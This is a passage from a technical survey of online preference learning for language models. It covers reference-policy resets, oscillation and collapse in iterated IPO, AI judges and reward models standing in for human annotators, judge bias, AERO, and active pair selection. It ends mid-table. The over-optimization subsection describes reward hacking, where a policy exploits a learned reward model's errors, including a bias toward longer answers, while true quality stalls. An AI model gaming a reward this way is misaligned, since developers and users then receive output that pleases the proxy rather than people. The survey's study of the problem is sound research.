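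Resetting the reference also makes errors persist. With a fixed reference, each round's policy depends only on the latest reward estimate, so a better estimate replaces a worse one. With a reset reference, the policy after K rounds is π0·exp(η·(R̂_1 + … + R̂_K)), up to normalization. If round 1 overrates a response by 1, then at η = 2 the response keeps an extra factor of 7.4 in every later policy, even if all later estimates are exact. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes this effect for noisy preference labels. A model trained on them becomes the next reference, so its bias enters the next objective and can grow over repeated rounds.

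One argument for resetting is that DPO can stall with a fixed reference. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025), which studies models that answer questions about images, points out that if π0 almost never gives the preferred response, the log-ratio in the DPO loss becomes very large as the model learns to give that response, and the gradient vanishes. For a developer who wants high J, this is the intended effect of the penalty. The log-ratio divided by η is the implied reward difference, and once that difference predicts the label with near certainty, the label gives no reason to change the policy further.

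Another argument for moving the reference is that a reset model produces better data. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection* shows that iteration raises the probability of good responses before the learner draws its next samples. This helps when good responses are rare under π0, but not when their probability is zero. The benefit comes from the model the responses are sampled from, not from the reference in the penalty. In the analysis of Kim and colleagues, the learner samples from its current model but still penalizes distance from π0.

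A developer can also reset the reference in each of K rounds and keep the total penalty the same by using η/K each time, much as the staged rejection sampling in the previous section raises η gradually. The final policy then uses the average of the K reward estimates, including the poor early ones, whereas with a fixed reference it uses only the last estimate.

Between the two extremes, the reference can be a mixture. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) derives an update whose reference is a weighted geometric average of π0 and the current policy. If α is the weight on the current policy, the logarithm of the policy follows

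log π_{t+1} = α·log π_t + (1 − α)·log π0 + ηR + constant,

which converges to π0·exp(ηR/(1 − α)), up to normalization. A partial reset therefore amounts to a fixed reference with η/(1 − α). At α = 0.5 the penalty ends up half as strong, and at α = 0.9 a tenth as strong.

### Oscillation and collapse in iterated training

This calculation assumes a fixed reward. Without one, the outcome of a round also depends on which opponents the responses are compared with. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) studies this for identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that uses win rates directly and does not assume Bradley–Terry. For one prompt, exact win rates P and opponents drawn from a distribution μ, the IPO solution is proportional to the reference times exp(η·Pμ), where Pμ lists each response's average win rate against those opponents. In round t,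 the opponents come from the current policy with probability λ and from a fixed distribution otherwise. The reference is the geometric mixture above, with weight α on the current policy.

In the cycle from the section on greedy sampling, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in two thirds of comparisons. The base reference is uniform, and the equilibrium gives each response a probability of one third. The table shows the update at η = 6 with all opponents drawn from the current policy (λ = 1), starting from probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

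| Round | Fixed reference (α = 0): A, B, C | Reset reference (α = 1): A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.36, 0.24, 0.40 | 0.54, 0.22, 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.28, 0.34, 0.37 | 0.52, 0.16, 0.32 |
| 6 | 0.34, 0.32, 0.34 | 0.18, 0.16, 0.66 |
| 11 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.10, 0.80, 0.09 |

The policy circles the equilibrium and approaches it when the reference is fixed. When the reference is reset, the favorite changes from A to C to B, and each new favorite is more dominant than the last. Annotators prefer C because the model mostly answers A, so the next model answers C, and then B starts to win.

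Chen, He and colleagues derive the condition for this. If each response beats the next with probability 1/2 + a, the policy cannot settle when

α² + a²η²λ²/3 > 1.

Near the equilibrium, one round multiplies the deviation by α and adds a perpendicular component of relative size aηλ/√3, so the left side is the square of the deviation's growth factor. A full reset makes the policy oscillate at every η, as long as some opponents come from the current policy. In the example, with a = 1/6 and λ = 1, the threshold is η = 4.5 at α = 0.9 and η = 10.4 at α = 0, so a fixed reference is not enough when the penalty is weak. Drawing half the opponents from a fixed distribution doubles both thresholds.

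They also prove that the policy converges to a single limit from any starting point, whatever the preferences, if

α + (ηλ/2) · ‖P − ½‖ < 1,

where the norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. For the cycle it is 0.29, so convergence is certain at α = 0 for η up to 6.9 and at α = 0.9 only up to 0.7. The condition becomes very strict with many responses. If each response ties with all but s others, it can be replaced by α + ηλs/4 < 1. With a thousand responses and no ties, this version allows η·λ of at most 0.004.

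Consistent preferences cause a different problem, which they call entropy collapse. They assume that responses have a ranking and that the preference between two responses is stronger the further apart they rank, as Bradley–Terry implies. With a full reset, the policy's entropy falls every round from some round on, and the policy converges to always giving the top response. With α below 1, the policy keeps some variety, but the lower bound on the top response's probability rises toward 1 as ηλ/(1 − α) grows.

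For three responses with rewards 1, 0.5 and 0, a uniform reference, η = 10, λ = 0.5 and uniform fixed opponents, their bound guarantees the top response a share of at least 70% at α = 0.9. The true share is far higher. The win rates of the top two responses differ by at least 0.108 against any mix of opponents, and α = 0.9 multiplies η by ten. In the limit, the top response is therefore more than 50,000 times as likely as the second, compared with about three times at α = 0. A less uniform reference would make little difference, because α = 0.9 makes the preferences' effect on the odds ten times larger and leaves the reference's effect unchanged.

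In an appendix, Chen, He and colleagues extend the analysis to DPO and reach the same qualitative conclusions. If the preferences follow Bradley–Terry exactly, the DPO solution for a given reference does not depend on the opponents. It therefore stays the same from round to round if the reference is fixed, and can concentrate further only if the reference moves.

They run the IPO update on preferences built from HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset in which people scored responses on several attributes. For each prompt they take four responses, choose one attribute at random for each pair, and turn the score difference into a win rate with the logistic function. This gives 118 prompts with cycles and 4,924 with strongly consistent preferences. Over 3,000 iterations, a larger α or ηλ increases the average oscillation on the prompts with cycles and drives the entropy close to zero on the strongly consistent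 ones. The runs involve no language model and mostly confirm the algebra. The cycles come partly from the construction, since judging pairs on different attributes can create a cycle even when each attribute alone gives a consistent ranking.

Oscillation and collapse take many rounds to develop. With a fixed reward, four rounds with a full reset give an effective η of 4η, and four rounds with α = 0.5 give 1.9η. With so few rounds, the main effect of moving the reference is that the penalty is up to four times weaker than the configured η implies.

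## Experiments with reward models and AI judges in place of people

The proofs assume that annotators have fixed preferences, but few experiments test that assumption on real annotators. Comparing five training methods with 77,000 labels each would take 385,000 human judgements, and another team could not repeat the experiment with the same people. Researchers therefore usually replace the annotators with a model.

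### What a simulated annotator can test

The preference labels usually come from a gold reward model, which is typically larger than the model being trained and was itself trained on human judgements. It scores both responses to a prompt, but the training data record only which one won. After training, the gold model also scores the new model's answers to fresh prompts.

Other teams ask a large language model to judge. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) have a judge grade each response from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness, and they treat the response with the higher average as the preferred one. They chose a judge to compare many methods at low cost, and write that they do not aim to fully replace human judgement.

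This design works well for testing whether online training beats offline training at an equal label budget. Both methods get labels from the same simulated annotator, whose standards stay fixed, so any difference in the results must come from the data or the training. The design cannot show that people would like the result. If the same gold model provides both the labels and the scores, a learner that picks up that model's quirks scores well for them.

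The choice of annotator also determines the answers to some of the theory's open questions in advance. An annotator that scores every response cannot produce cyclic preferences, so these experiments cannot show whether the general preference model is needed. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) converts the two responses' scores into a win probability with the Bradley–Terry formula and samples the label from it, so the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly.

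In *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026), the response with the higher score always wins. These labels show which response has the higher reward, but not how much higher. J depends on the size of the rewards relative to the KL penalty, so a learner cannot find the policy that maximizes J from these labels alone.

### The experiments of 2023 and 2024

Xiong and colleagues tested their algorithms on a model with 3 billion parameters. The gold model was UltraRM-13B, a public reward model with 13 billion parameters. The prompts came from an Anthropic dataset of conversations about helpfulness. They set η to 10.

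The offline learner ran DPO on 77,000 labelled pairs. The hybrid learner started with 25,000 of those pairs and collected 52,000 new ones over three rounds, so both used the same number of labels.

| Method | Gold reward, familiar prompts | Gold reward, unfamiliar prompts | Mean response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.27 | −0.21 | not given |
| Offline DPO | 2.15 | 1.71 | 241 |
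| Multi-step rejection sampling (offline) | 2.59 | 2.41 | 240 |
| Hybrid DPO | 2.67 | 2.46 | 263 |

The hybrid learner beat offline DPO by 0.52 on familiar prompts and 0.75 on unfamiliar ones. Xiong and colleagues used the gold model to pick the best DPO checkpoint, so the baseline was not weak. They also plotted gold reward against KL from π0, which comes closer to measuring J than a reward score alone. Each round of hybrid training gave a higher reward than the round before at the same KL.

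However, new gold labels explain only a small part of the gain. The third method fits a reward model to the same 77,000 pairs and uses it to label the trained model's later responses. It uses no more gold labels, yet achieves 85% of the hybrid learner's gain on familiar prompts and 93% on unfamiliar ones. There is only one figure for each method, so the remaining difference of 0.08 could be due to chance. Most of the benefit in this experiment seems to come from training on responses closer to the current model's own, regardless of which model labels them.

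The prompts that were new to the learner came from UltraFeedback, a dataset that was part of the gold model's training data. The test therefore does not show how well the gold model performs on data it was not trained on.

Xiong and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to compare the models on 100 familiar and 100 unfamiliar prompts. On familiar prompts the hybrid model won 42 comparisons against offline DPO, lost 13 and tied 45. On unfamiliar prompts they report a score of 0.59, but their counts of 25 wins, 21 losses and 54 ties give 0.52 if a tie counts as half a win. Another method has the same three counts, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error.

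Singhal and colleagues describe two other papers from 2024 that changed how often the learner collects labels. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues collected new comparisons in a few rounds, as Xiong and colleagues had done. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues collected a new pair from the current model at every gradient step. This method is the online DPO of the earlier sections and is now a common baseline.

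### Online against offline training in 2026

Asghari and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, ran a much larger comparison. They trained Gemma models with 9 billion parameters on up to 200,000 prompts, with one label per prompt. The annotator was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. They compared four methods:

1. Offline training draws all responses from π0, fits a reward model once and then trains the policy.
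2. Periodic training repeats this after every 25,600 labels, using the latest policy to draw the new responses, which amounts to about eight rounds over the whole run.
3. Online training updates both the reward model and the policy after every 64 labels, or about 3,100 times.
4. Exploring online training also chooses the pair of responses whose label should be most informative.

The measure was how often the simulated annotator preferred the trained model's responses to the starting model's on 1,000 new prompts. All three alternatives did much better than offline training. The exploring method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match what offline training achieved with 200,000. This more than tenfold reduction in labels combines the effects of online training and of choosing informative pairs, which the next section covers.

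Asghari and colleagues also claim a gain of 1,000 times at a million labels, but this is an extrapolation. They fitted a curve with two free parameters to each method's win rates and extended both curves. By that extrapolation, offline training would need a billion labels to match, 5,000 times the most they gave it.

The result is very sensitive to the shape of the curves. The two quoted gains imply that the number of offline labels needed grows as the 2.2 power of the number of online labels. If the power were 1.5, the gain at a million labels would be about 70-fold.

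The experiment's objective also differs from J. Its KL penalty keeps the policy close to a running average of its own recent parameters, so the reference changes during training. The KL divergence is also reversed, averaging over responses from the reference instead of the policy. The experiment is therefore good evidence for collecting labels during training, but it does not test the theorems about regret in J.

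### Over-optimization and length

Reward hacking, described in the first section, can get worse as training continues. The estimated reward keeps rising while the gold reward stalls or falls. Researchers call this over-optimization, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). Xiong and colleagues conclude from that paper that a learned reward becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from π0, while the gold reward stays reliable over a wide range of KL divergence.

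Online training should counter this, because each new batch of labels corrects overestimates, but Asghari and colleagues report that earlier online algorithms "tank" after some number of batches. Stopping before the collapse or lowering the learning rate avoided it, but both reduced performance. They prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to the training signal for each response, which is normally its predicted win rate against the other response minus one half. Without the constant, the two signals sum to zero when a pair is trained in both orders, so training pushes one response up as much as it pushes the other down.

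Singhal and colleagues provide a milder example. They trained Llama-3.2-1B with online DPO and measured how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred its answers to those of a reference model, after correcting for length. The win rate was 8.1% before training, 10.2% after 38,400 labels and 8.8% after 64,000. These are single runs, so the decline may be partly noise.

These experiments cannot detect a second kind of over-optimization, in which the policy learns the gold model's own errors. The gold model is an imperfect copy of human preferences. Online labels do not correct its errors, and a more efficient learner reproduces them more exactly.

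Length is the best-known example because many reward models favor long answers. In the 3B experiment of Xiong and colleagues, the hybrid model's average response length rose from 161 in the first round to 243 in the second and 263 in the third. Offline DPO's responses averaged 241, so length probably does not explain the hybrid model's whole advantage over it, but it may explain part of the improvement between rounds.

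A larger experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model and the same gold model. The trained model was tested on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with its own. After three rounds, the trained model won 30.5% of the comparisons, or 24.2% after correcting for answer length. The length-corrected score rose with each round and ended above that of offline DPO, so longer answers were not the only reason for the improvement. A later version with a stronger reward model and better-filtered prompts reached 34.8% after the same correction.

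### How well judges agree with people

Xiong and colleagues cite an agreement rate of about 70% between two human annotators, which limits how often any judge can agree with an annotator. If a share p of people prefers the first of two responses, two random annotators agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². When this probability averages 70% over all pairs, a perfect judge, who always picks the response that most people prefer, agrees with a random annotator between 70% and 82% of the time. The judge agrees 70% of the time if people are unanimous on 40% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, and 82% of the time if they split 82 to 18 on every pair.

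A judge that agrees with people 70% of the time could therefore be perfect, or it could be consistently wrong on many pairs. Telling the two apart requires several human labels per pair.

Much higher numbers are often cited for benchmarks with AI judges. AlpacaEval's length-controlled scores have a correlation of 0.98 with the rankings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers. But this correlation is between rankings of whole models, where averaging over hundreds of prompts reduces random errors and large differences in quality are easy to detect. It doesn't show that the judge can accurately compare two versions of the same model when one has learned to write longer answers.

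Some teams have people check a small sample. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026), four paid annotators compared models that an AI judge had already scored, with 250 comparisons per pair of models. Their verdicts were similar to the judge's. At that sample size, the standard error of a win rate near one half is about three percentage points, so such a check can confirm only large differences.

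The main simulated annotators in the 2026 experiments of Asghari and colleagues and of Singhal and colleagues are built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1, both models from 2024. These experiments therefore do not show how closely a learner could match people if a current model gave the labels.

### What a fixed bias does to the regret

If the judge's rewards are the true rewards plus a fixed error, its labels follow the Bradley–Terry model for the wrong reward. The regret bounds still hold for J computed with the judge's rewards. But once the learner has matched the judge, the gap in J under the true rewards stops shrinking, and the regret measured with those rewards grows linearly with the number of rounds.

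In the three-response example, suppose the judge underrates the third response by 0.2. Its win rate against the second response falls from 62% to 57%, a difference too small to notice in a small sample. At η = 2, this error leaves the same gap of 0.0057 calculated earlier, but now more labels cannot remove it. At η = 10, the gap is 0.021. Over 10,000 rounds, these gaps add up to regrets of 57 and 212, still far lower than the regrets of about 1,000 and 5,300 from keeping π0.

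For small errors, the gap is proportional to η times the square of the bias, as in the proofs of logarithmic regret. A slightly biased judge therefore does little harm when the penalty is strong (small η). When the penalty is weak, the policy follows the judge's rewards more closely, including their errors.

The bias also limits how many labels are worth collecting. About 100 duels between two responses are enough to estimate their reward difference with a standard error of 0.2. After that, the judge's bias exceeds the noise, so more of its labels hardly help.

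Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, derive the gap for linear rewards. For a pair z, let δ(z) be the judge's win rate for the first response minus people's win rate for it, and let X(z) be the difference between the features of the two responses. Define b as the average of δ(z) · X(z) over the pairs that the judge labels. A learner that treats the judge's labels as human labels then ends up with weights that are wrong by

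H⁻¹b, and its gap is ½ · (H⁻¹b)ᵀ G (H⁻¹b).

Here H is the average of XXᵀ, weighted by the slope of the logistic curve, and G is η times the covariance of the features under the Gibbs policy. Both are averages along the line between the true and fitted weights.

The formula shows that the size of the judge's errors matters less than their direction. Errors with no consistent relation to the features cancel in b. They may not cancel on a different set of prompts, though, and a learner that selects its own comparisons changes the set.

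Suppose that people do not care about length, and that a judge prefers the longer answer 60% of the time on coding prompts and 40% of the time on chat prompts. With equal numbers of both, the longer answer wins half the time, and the learner correctly gives length no reward. If the learner chooses coding prompts 80% of the time, the longer answer wins 56% of duels, and length gets a reward of 0.24. At η = 2, a model that started out giving long and short answers equally often then gives the long one 62% of the time, and its suboptimality gap is 0.014.

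Calibration does not solve this problem. A judge is calibrated if people prefer the first response in 60% of the pairs to which it assigns a 60% win rate, and likewise for other win rates. Du and colleagues point out that calibration holds only on average over the pairs used to check it, so it can fail on the pairs that a learner selects.

One proposal is to estimate the AI judge's bias together with the reward. This models the judge's log-odds for a pair as the true reward difference plus a second linear term for the bias, with its own features and weights. Human labels depend only on the first term, so a small number of them can separate the reward from the bias.

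The method depends on the bias having a simpler form than the reward. If the bias can take any form that the reward can take, the judge's labels determine only the sum of the two, and all the information about what people want must come from human labels.

Du and colleagues test this on 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena with verdicts from 17 AI judges. The learner gets 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 labels from a judge. Adding randomly chosen judge labels to the human ones reduced the gap by 73%, but the learner's accuracy in predicting human choices rose only from 56.8% to 58.2%. Du and colleagues measured the gap against a reward fitted to earlier human labels, so here too a model replaces people. They also used 8,575 earlier comparisons with both human and judge labels to learn each judge's bias, and did not count these toward the budget.

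Other theoretical work assumes that an adversary corrupts some of the labels. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (2024) proves lower bounds on regret of order d√T and dC, where d is the number of features, T the number of rounds and C the number of corrupted comparisons. If a judge corrupts a fixed share of its labels, C grows in proportion to T, and so does the second bound. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) uses a similar construction to show that a learner incurs more regret if it treats every source of labels as perfect. Both results are for the worst case, and a judge's actual errors may do less damage.

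### Asking the better annotator only when unsure

If one annotator is cheap and another is accurate, a learner can save money by sending only the uncertain cases to the accurate one. AERO does this for whole prompts. Its cheap annotator is the learner's own reward model, which has 20 separate output heads trained from different starting points. The accurate annotator is Skywork-Reward, a public reward model with 8 billion parameters that stands in for people. In each round, the learner does the following:

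1. Take 128 prompts and draw 20 responses to each from the current policy.
2. Let each of the 20 heads vote for its favorite response. Measure the disagreement by the entropy of the votes, which is 0 if all heads agree and 0.69 if they split evenly between two responses.
3. Split the batch into prompts with high and low disagreement at the threshold that best separates the two groups.
4. For prompts with high disagreement, choose a pair on which the heads differ and ask the accurate annotator.
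5. For prompts with low disagreement, choose the pair about which the heads are most confident and use their average prediction as the label.
6. Update the policy by DPO on both kinds of labels, but update the reward model only on the accurate ones.

The last rule prevents the reward model from training on its own predictions. The table gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, with the number of accurate labels in parentheses. SEA is a 2024 method that also explores on purpose and produces some of the labels itself, but does not choose which prompts to send to the accurate annotator.

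| Model | Untrained | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.1 | 8.8 (64,000) | 11.5 (45,300) | 11.7 (27,300) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.1 | 12.9 (64,000) | 14.2 (45,300) | 15.3 (31,500) |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.7 | 40.5 (38,400) | 44.4 (27,300) | 44.4 (18,300) |

AERO matched or beat the other methods while using the fewest accurate labels. Its quality was clearly better than SEA's only on Qwen, but it needed 30% to 40% fewer labels on all three models. Singhal and colleagues also tried choosing the same proportion of prompts for the accurate annotator at random. This gave a lower average win rate at every label budget, so choosing prompts by disagreement helps.

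Results were less favorable on a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts with GPT-4.1 as the judge. After correction for length and formatting, the 8B model scored 17.0 before training, 17.2 after AERO and 17.7 after Online DPO. The margins of error are about 1.5 points, so none of these differences is meaningful. The same AERO training had raised the model's AlpacaEval score by 15 points, so the measured improvement depends heavily on the prompts and the AI judge.

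Singhal and colleagues checked 6,381 of the learner's own labels against the accurate annotator, and 76.4% agreed. These labels were for the pairs the heads were most confident about. If the same rate held over a full run of the 1B model, about 7,800 of its 33,000 synthetic labels would be wrong.

Some of these errors could persist. If all 20 heads make the same mistake on a kind of prompt, they agree, and the learner is unlikely to query the accurate annotator about it. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026), which ranks models rather than training them, uses a judge's predictions to decide which pairs to send to people, but gives every pair some chance of a human label. A similar rule in AERO would let it find shared mistakes but would require some extra labels.

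AERO also discards pairs for which the heads on average predict a win rate between roughly 29% and 71%. Singhal and colleagues regard these close pairs as ambiguous, but under the Bradley–Terry model they give the most precise information about a reward difference. Removing the filter made little difference in their experiment, but their annotator has no noise. With human annotators, labels on close pairs would be much noisier, and the filter might matter more.

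AERO needs fewer labels than online DPO but more computation, because it generates 20 responses for every prompt. Over three runs of the 1B model, AERO used 81,800 accurate labels and about 160 GPU-hours, while online DPO used 192,000 labels and about 67 GPU-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, AERO is cheaper if an accurate label costs more than about a sixth of a cent, as any label from a paid annotator would.

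## Experiments on active exploration and selection

AERO needs fewer accurate labels partly because it chooses its questions and partly because it labels pairs itself. A separate question is whether a learner that only explores deliberately ends up with a better language model than one that uses the same number of labels on random comparisons.

A developer can influence which comparisons get labeled in three ways. A bonus in the training loss changes which responses the model generates. Pair selection draws several responses to each prompt and sends the annotator the two that look most useful. Prompt selection decides which prompts to label. The theorems about deliberate exploration mostly cover methods that change what the model generates, while most of the experiments test methods that choose among existing responses.

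Most of the evidence comes from four 2026 studies. Two of them, by Asghari and colleagues and by Melikidze and colleagues, were described in the previous section. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared active and random selection in online DPO. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) trained only reward models, but on human labels.

| Study | What it trains | Labels | Annotator | Random baseline | Repeated runs |
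|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asghari and colleagues | Gemma 9B, online | Up to 200,000 | Reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro | Two of 16 responses from the current model | No variation stated |
| Melikidze and colleagues | An 8B Llama model, after all labels are in | About 60,000 | Qwen 3 235B as judge | Two responses from a pool of 30 other models | Five, for two of the rules |
| Oh and colleagues | Four models of 1.7B to 7B, online | About 10,000 | Three reward models and the GPT-5 family | Random pairs from the current model | Three |
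| Zhao and Jun | Reward model on a frozen Gemma 2 2B | Batches of 50 | People (Anthropic's dataset) | Random pairs from the dataset | 50 |

### Bonuses in the training loss

XPO, VPO, DEPO and SELM (self-exploring language models, 2024) all add an optimistic term to the training loss. According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier work on active exploration, including XPO, reported reducing the number of labels needed by a factor of two to five, on a narrower range of prompts than their own. Zhang and colleagues report that DEPO consistently beat strong baselines.

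Such gains are hard to attribute to exploration alone, because a bonus changes the loss as well as the data. XPO lowers the probability of responses that π0 tends to give, which moves the policy away from its starting point faster even if the new data are no better. A control that trains with the bonus on data collected without it would separate the two effects.

DEPO's bonus is also weaker in practice than in the proof. Zhang and colleagues' training loss applies the bonus only to responses the model has already sampled, so it cannot directly promote one that has never come up. Let a be the reward the policy implies for a sampled response, (1/η) · log(π/π0), and let c be the uncertainty bonus. The loss pushes the response's probability up with a strength proportional to the slope of the logistic curve at a + c. Raising c from 0 to 1 increases the slope from 0.10 to 0.20 at a = −2, but reduces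 it from 0.25 to 0.20 at a = 0. The bonus therefore strengthens the push only on responses that the policy has already made much rarer than they were under π0. This suits the method's purpose of stopping a model from dropping responses it has misjudged.

Detailed results for an exploration bonus are available only for mathematics problems, where a program checks the answers. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) adds an elliptical bonus to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that judges each response against others to the same prompt. The bonus is larger when the model's internal activations for a response differ from those for the rest of its group.

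The metric was the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, 80 answers from a 7B model trained with the exploration bonus did as well as 256 from the same model trained without it. Ordinary GRPO raised the pass rate for small k, but for large k the rate could fall below that of the untrained model. The bonus removed this loss. These results support the idea that exploration preserves coverage. However, the saving is in answers sampled after training, and the experiment did not use preference comparisons.

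### Estimating uncertainty in a large model

Every method needs a measure of the learner's uncertainty, but the theory's confidence sets are infeasible to compute for a neural network. Asghari and colleagues instead use an ensemble of 100 heads, which are small networks that take the reward model's last-layer activations as input. Each head is the sum of a trained network and a fixed random one. The trained part learns to cancel the random part where labels are plentiful, but elsewhere the random parts remain and the heads disagree. The ensemble increases the number of parameters by less than 5%.

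Melikidze and colleagues also train an ensemble on frozen activations, and they pull each head toward its random starting point to keep the heads from converging. A small penalty keeps the rewards centered on zero. Without it, two heads could differ only by a constant and agree on every comparison, but their rewards would differ, which would be counted as uncertainty. Asghari and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring disagreement about win rates, in which the constant cancels.

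Both ensembles share one set of activations. If these are nearly the same for two answers, such as a correct calculation and one with a single wrong digit, all the heads may score the answers as equally good. Asghari and colleagues list modeling uncertainty deeper in the network as future work.

Tuyls and colleagues found that averaging activations over all the tokens of a response was more than twice as sample-efficient as using the last token alone. Melikidze and colleagues use the last token, so the rules built on these estimates might perform better with averaged activations, though the two tasks differ and the factor of two may not carry over.

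Oh and colleagues follow an earlier method, active preference learning, which uses no ensemble. It picks prompts by the entropy of the model's answers, estimated as the average of −log π over several samples. This measures how varied the answers are, not how little the learner knows about people's preferences. Answers to a request for a poem have high entropy even if the learner knows exactly which poems people like. The total −log π also grows with length, so the formula as written favors prompts with long answers.

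### Which pair each rule picks

Suppose the two heads of an ensemble predict the reward differences in the second column for four pairs. The other columns give each pair's score under four selection rules, with confidence bounds at two standard deviations.

| Pair | Predicted difference, by head | Spread in predicted win rate | Width minus margin | Optimistic win rate | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
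| A | −0.2 and 0.4 | 0.07 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.1 |
| B | −0.5 and 1.5 | 0.22 | 1.5 | 0.92 | 0.5 |
| C | 1.8 and 4.2 | 0.06 | −0.6 | 0.995 | 3.0 |
| D | 3.2 and 3.8 | 0.01 | −2.9 | 0.98 | 3.5 |

Asghari and colleagues choose the pair with the largest spread in predicted win rate, which is B. Zhao and Jun subtract the estimated margin from the width of the confidence interval and choose the pair with the largest result, which is also B. DeltaUCB, one of two new rules from Melikidze and colleagues, chooses the pair that could have the most lopsided outcome, which is C. Oh and colleagues choose the pair with the largest margin, which is D. The heads agree on D and predict that the better response will win 97% of the time, so the label will almost always match the prediction. Papers call all four rules active selection, although the rules favor nearly opposite kinds of pairs.

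### Pairs for a reward model

Query selection has been studied longest in reward model training. According to Asghari and colleagues, their team's earlier paper, *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), found that choosing queries by uncertainty can greatly improve a reward model. The experiment kept the language model fixed, so it did not test whether a better reward model leads to a better policy.

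Zhao and Jun give an example of why selection can help. It has 100 unrelated pairs, with a reward difference of 1 in 99 of them and 0.1 in the last. A rule that only shrinks the widest confidence interval spreads its labels almost evenly and stops when the winner of the hardest pair is clear, after about 100/0.1² = 10,000 labels, ignoring constants and logarithms. Their rule stops labeling each pair once its winner is clear, and needs about 100 + 1/0.1² = 200 labels.

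On Anthropic's human comparisons, selecting data with Zhao and Jun's rule led to better predictions of held-out choices than random selection or four other methods. Methods that reduce overall uncertainty did well early and then stalled, while picking the closest pairs did badly early and caught up later. Zhao and Jun also used the reward models to pick the best of eight answers to each prompt, and two public reward models scored the picks. Their rule tended to do better than every baseline, although some confidence intervals included zero.

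Their goal is to identify the winner of each pair, which is not enough to maximize J. Both heads predict the same winner in pair C, so the rule would not select it for labeling. But suppose π0 gives the better response 1% of the time. At η = 2, the best policy gives it 27% of the time if the reward difference is 1.8 and 98% of the time if the difference is 4.2, so finding the best policy still requires labels on this pair.

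Asghari and colleagues train the reward model and the policy at the same time. For each prompt they sample 16 responses from the current model, and their random baseline picks two of these at random for labelling. One example prompt asks whether a sentence about water intake is negative or positive. The pair with the least spread was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral." A random pair will often be like the first, and the reward model then learns nothing about sentiment from its label.

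They conclude that online learning and exploration each bring enormous gains, but their tenfold saving comes from both together, so it does not measure how much exploration improves on random pairs.

### Pairs for DPO

Melikidze and colleagues chose pairs from the answers of 30 open models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, and a judge labelled one pair per prompt. Each batch of labels guided later choices of pairs, but the policy did not change during collection. The researchers then trained an 8B model on the dataset with DPO. The table gives the gain in this model's average score on four benchmarks, which was 0.506 before DPO, and the gain of a separate reward model on RewardBench 2.

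| Rule | Judge's mean score, chosen and rejected | Gain with DPO | Gain of reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.52 and 3.56 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax (most uncertain win rate) | 3.67 and 3.16 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling (two likely winners) | 4.86 and 4.58 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| DRTS (likely best against likely worst) | 4.75 and 1.97 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 and 2.11 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
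| DeltaQwen (always Qwen 3 32B over 0.6B) | 4.55 and 2.92 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Two selection rules from the dueling bandit literature, InfoMax and double Thompson sampling, did worse than random selection when used for DPO, and so did a third rule. Rules that favored pairs with large differences in quality did much better. DPO trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected by these rules beat DPO trained on 60,000 random pairs.

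The headline figures somewhat overstate the gains. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated DRTS and DeltaUCB with five seeds, the average gains with DPO were 0.114 and 0.101 (standard deviation 0.006), still far above random selection. But the reward-model gains fell to 0.277 and 0.282, no better than the single figure for random pairs.

DeltaQwen, the best rule for DPO, needs no labels because it assumes that the larger model's answer is better. Its success suggests that DPO here mainly trains the model to write more like a strong model and less like a weak one, so the gains may have little to do with learning preferences efficiently. In online RLHF, both responses usually come from the model in training, so there is no 671B model to supply the better one. The advantage also depends on the training method, since random selection performed remarkably well with IPO and SimPO, both relatives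 of DPO, once the dataset was large.

Oh and colleagues tested the online case. They drew several candidates from the current model and labelled some pairs. Training ran for 625 steps on batches of 64 pairs, using each pair four times, which implies about 10,000 labels. Random and active selection had the same budget. The table gives the percentage win rate against the starting model, with the standard deviation over three seeds, for every setting judged by a GPT-5 model.

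| Task and model | Judge | Random | Active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-5-mini | 85.5 ± 2.9 | 78.5 ± 5.2 |
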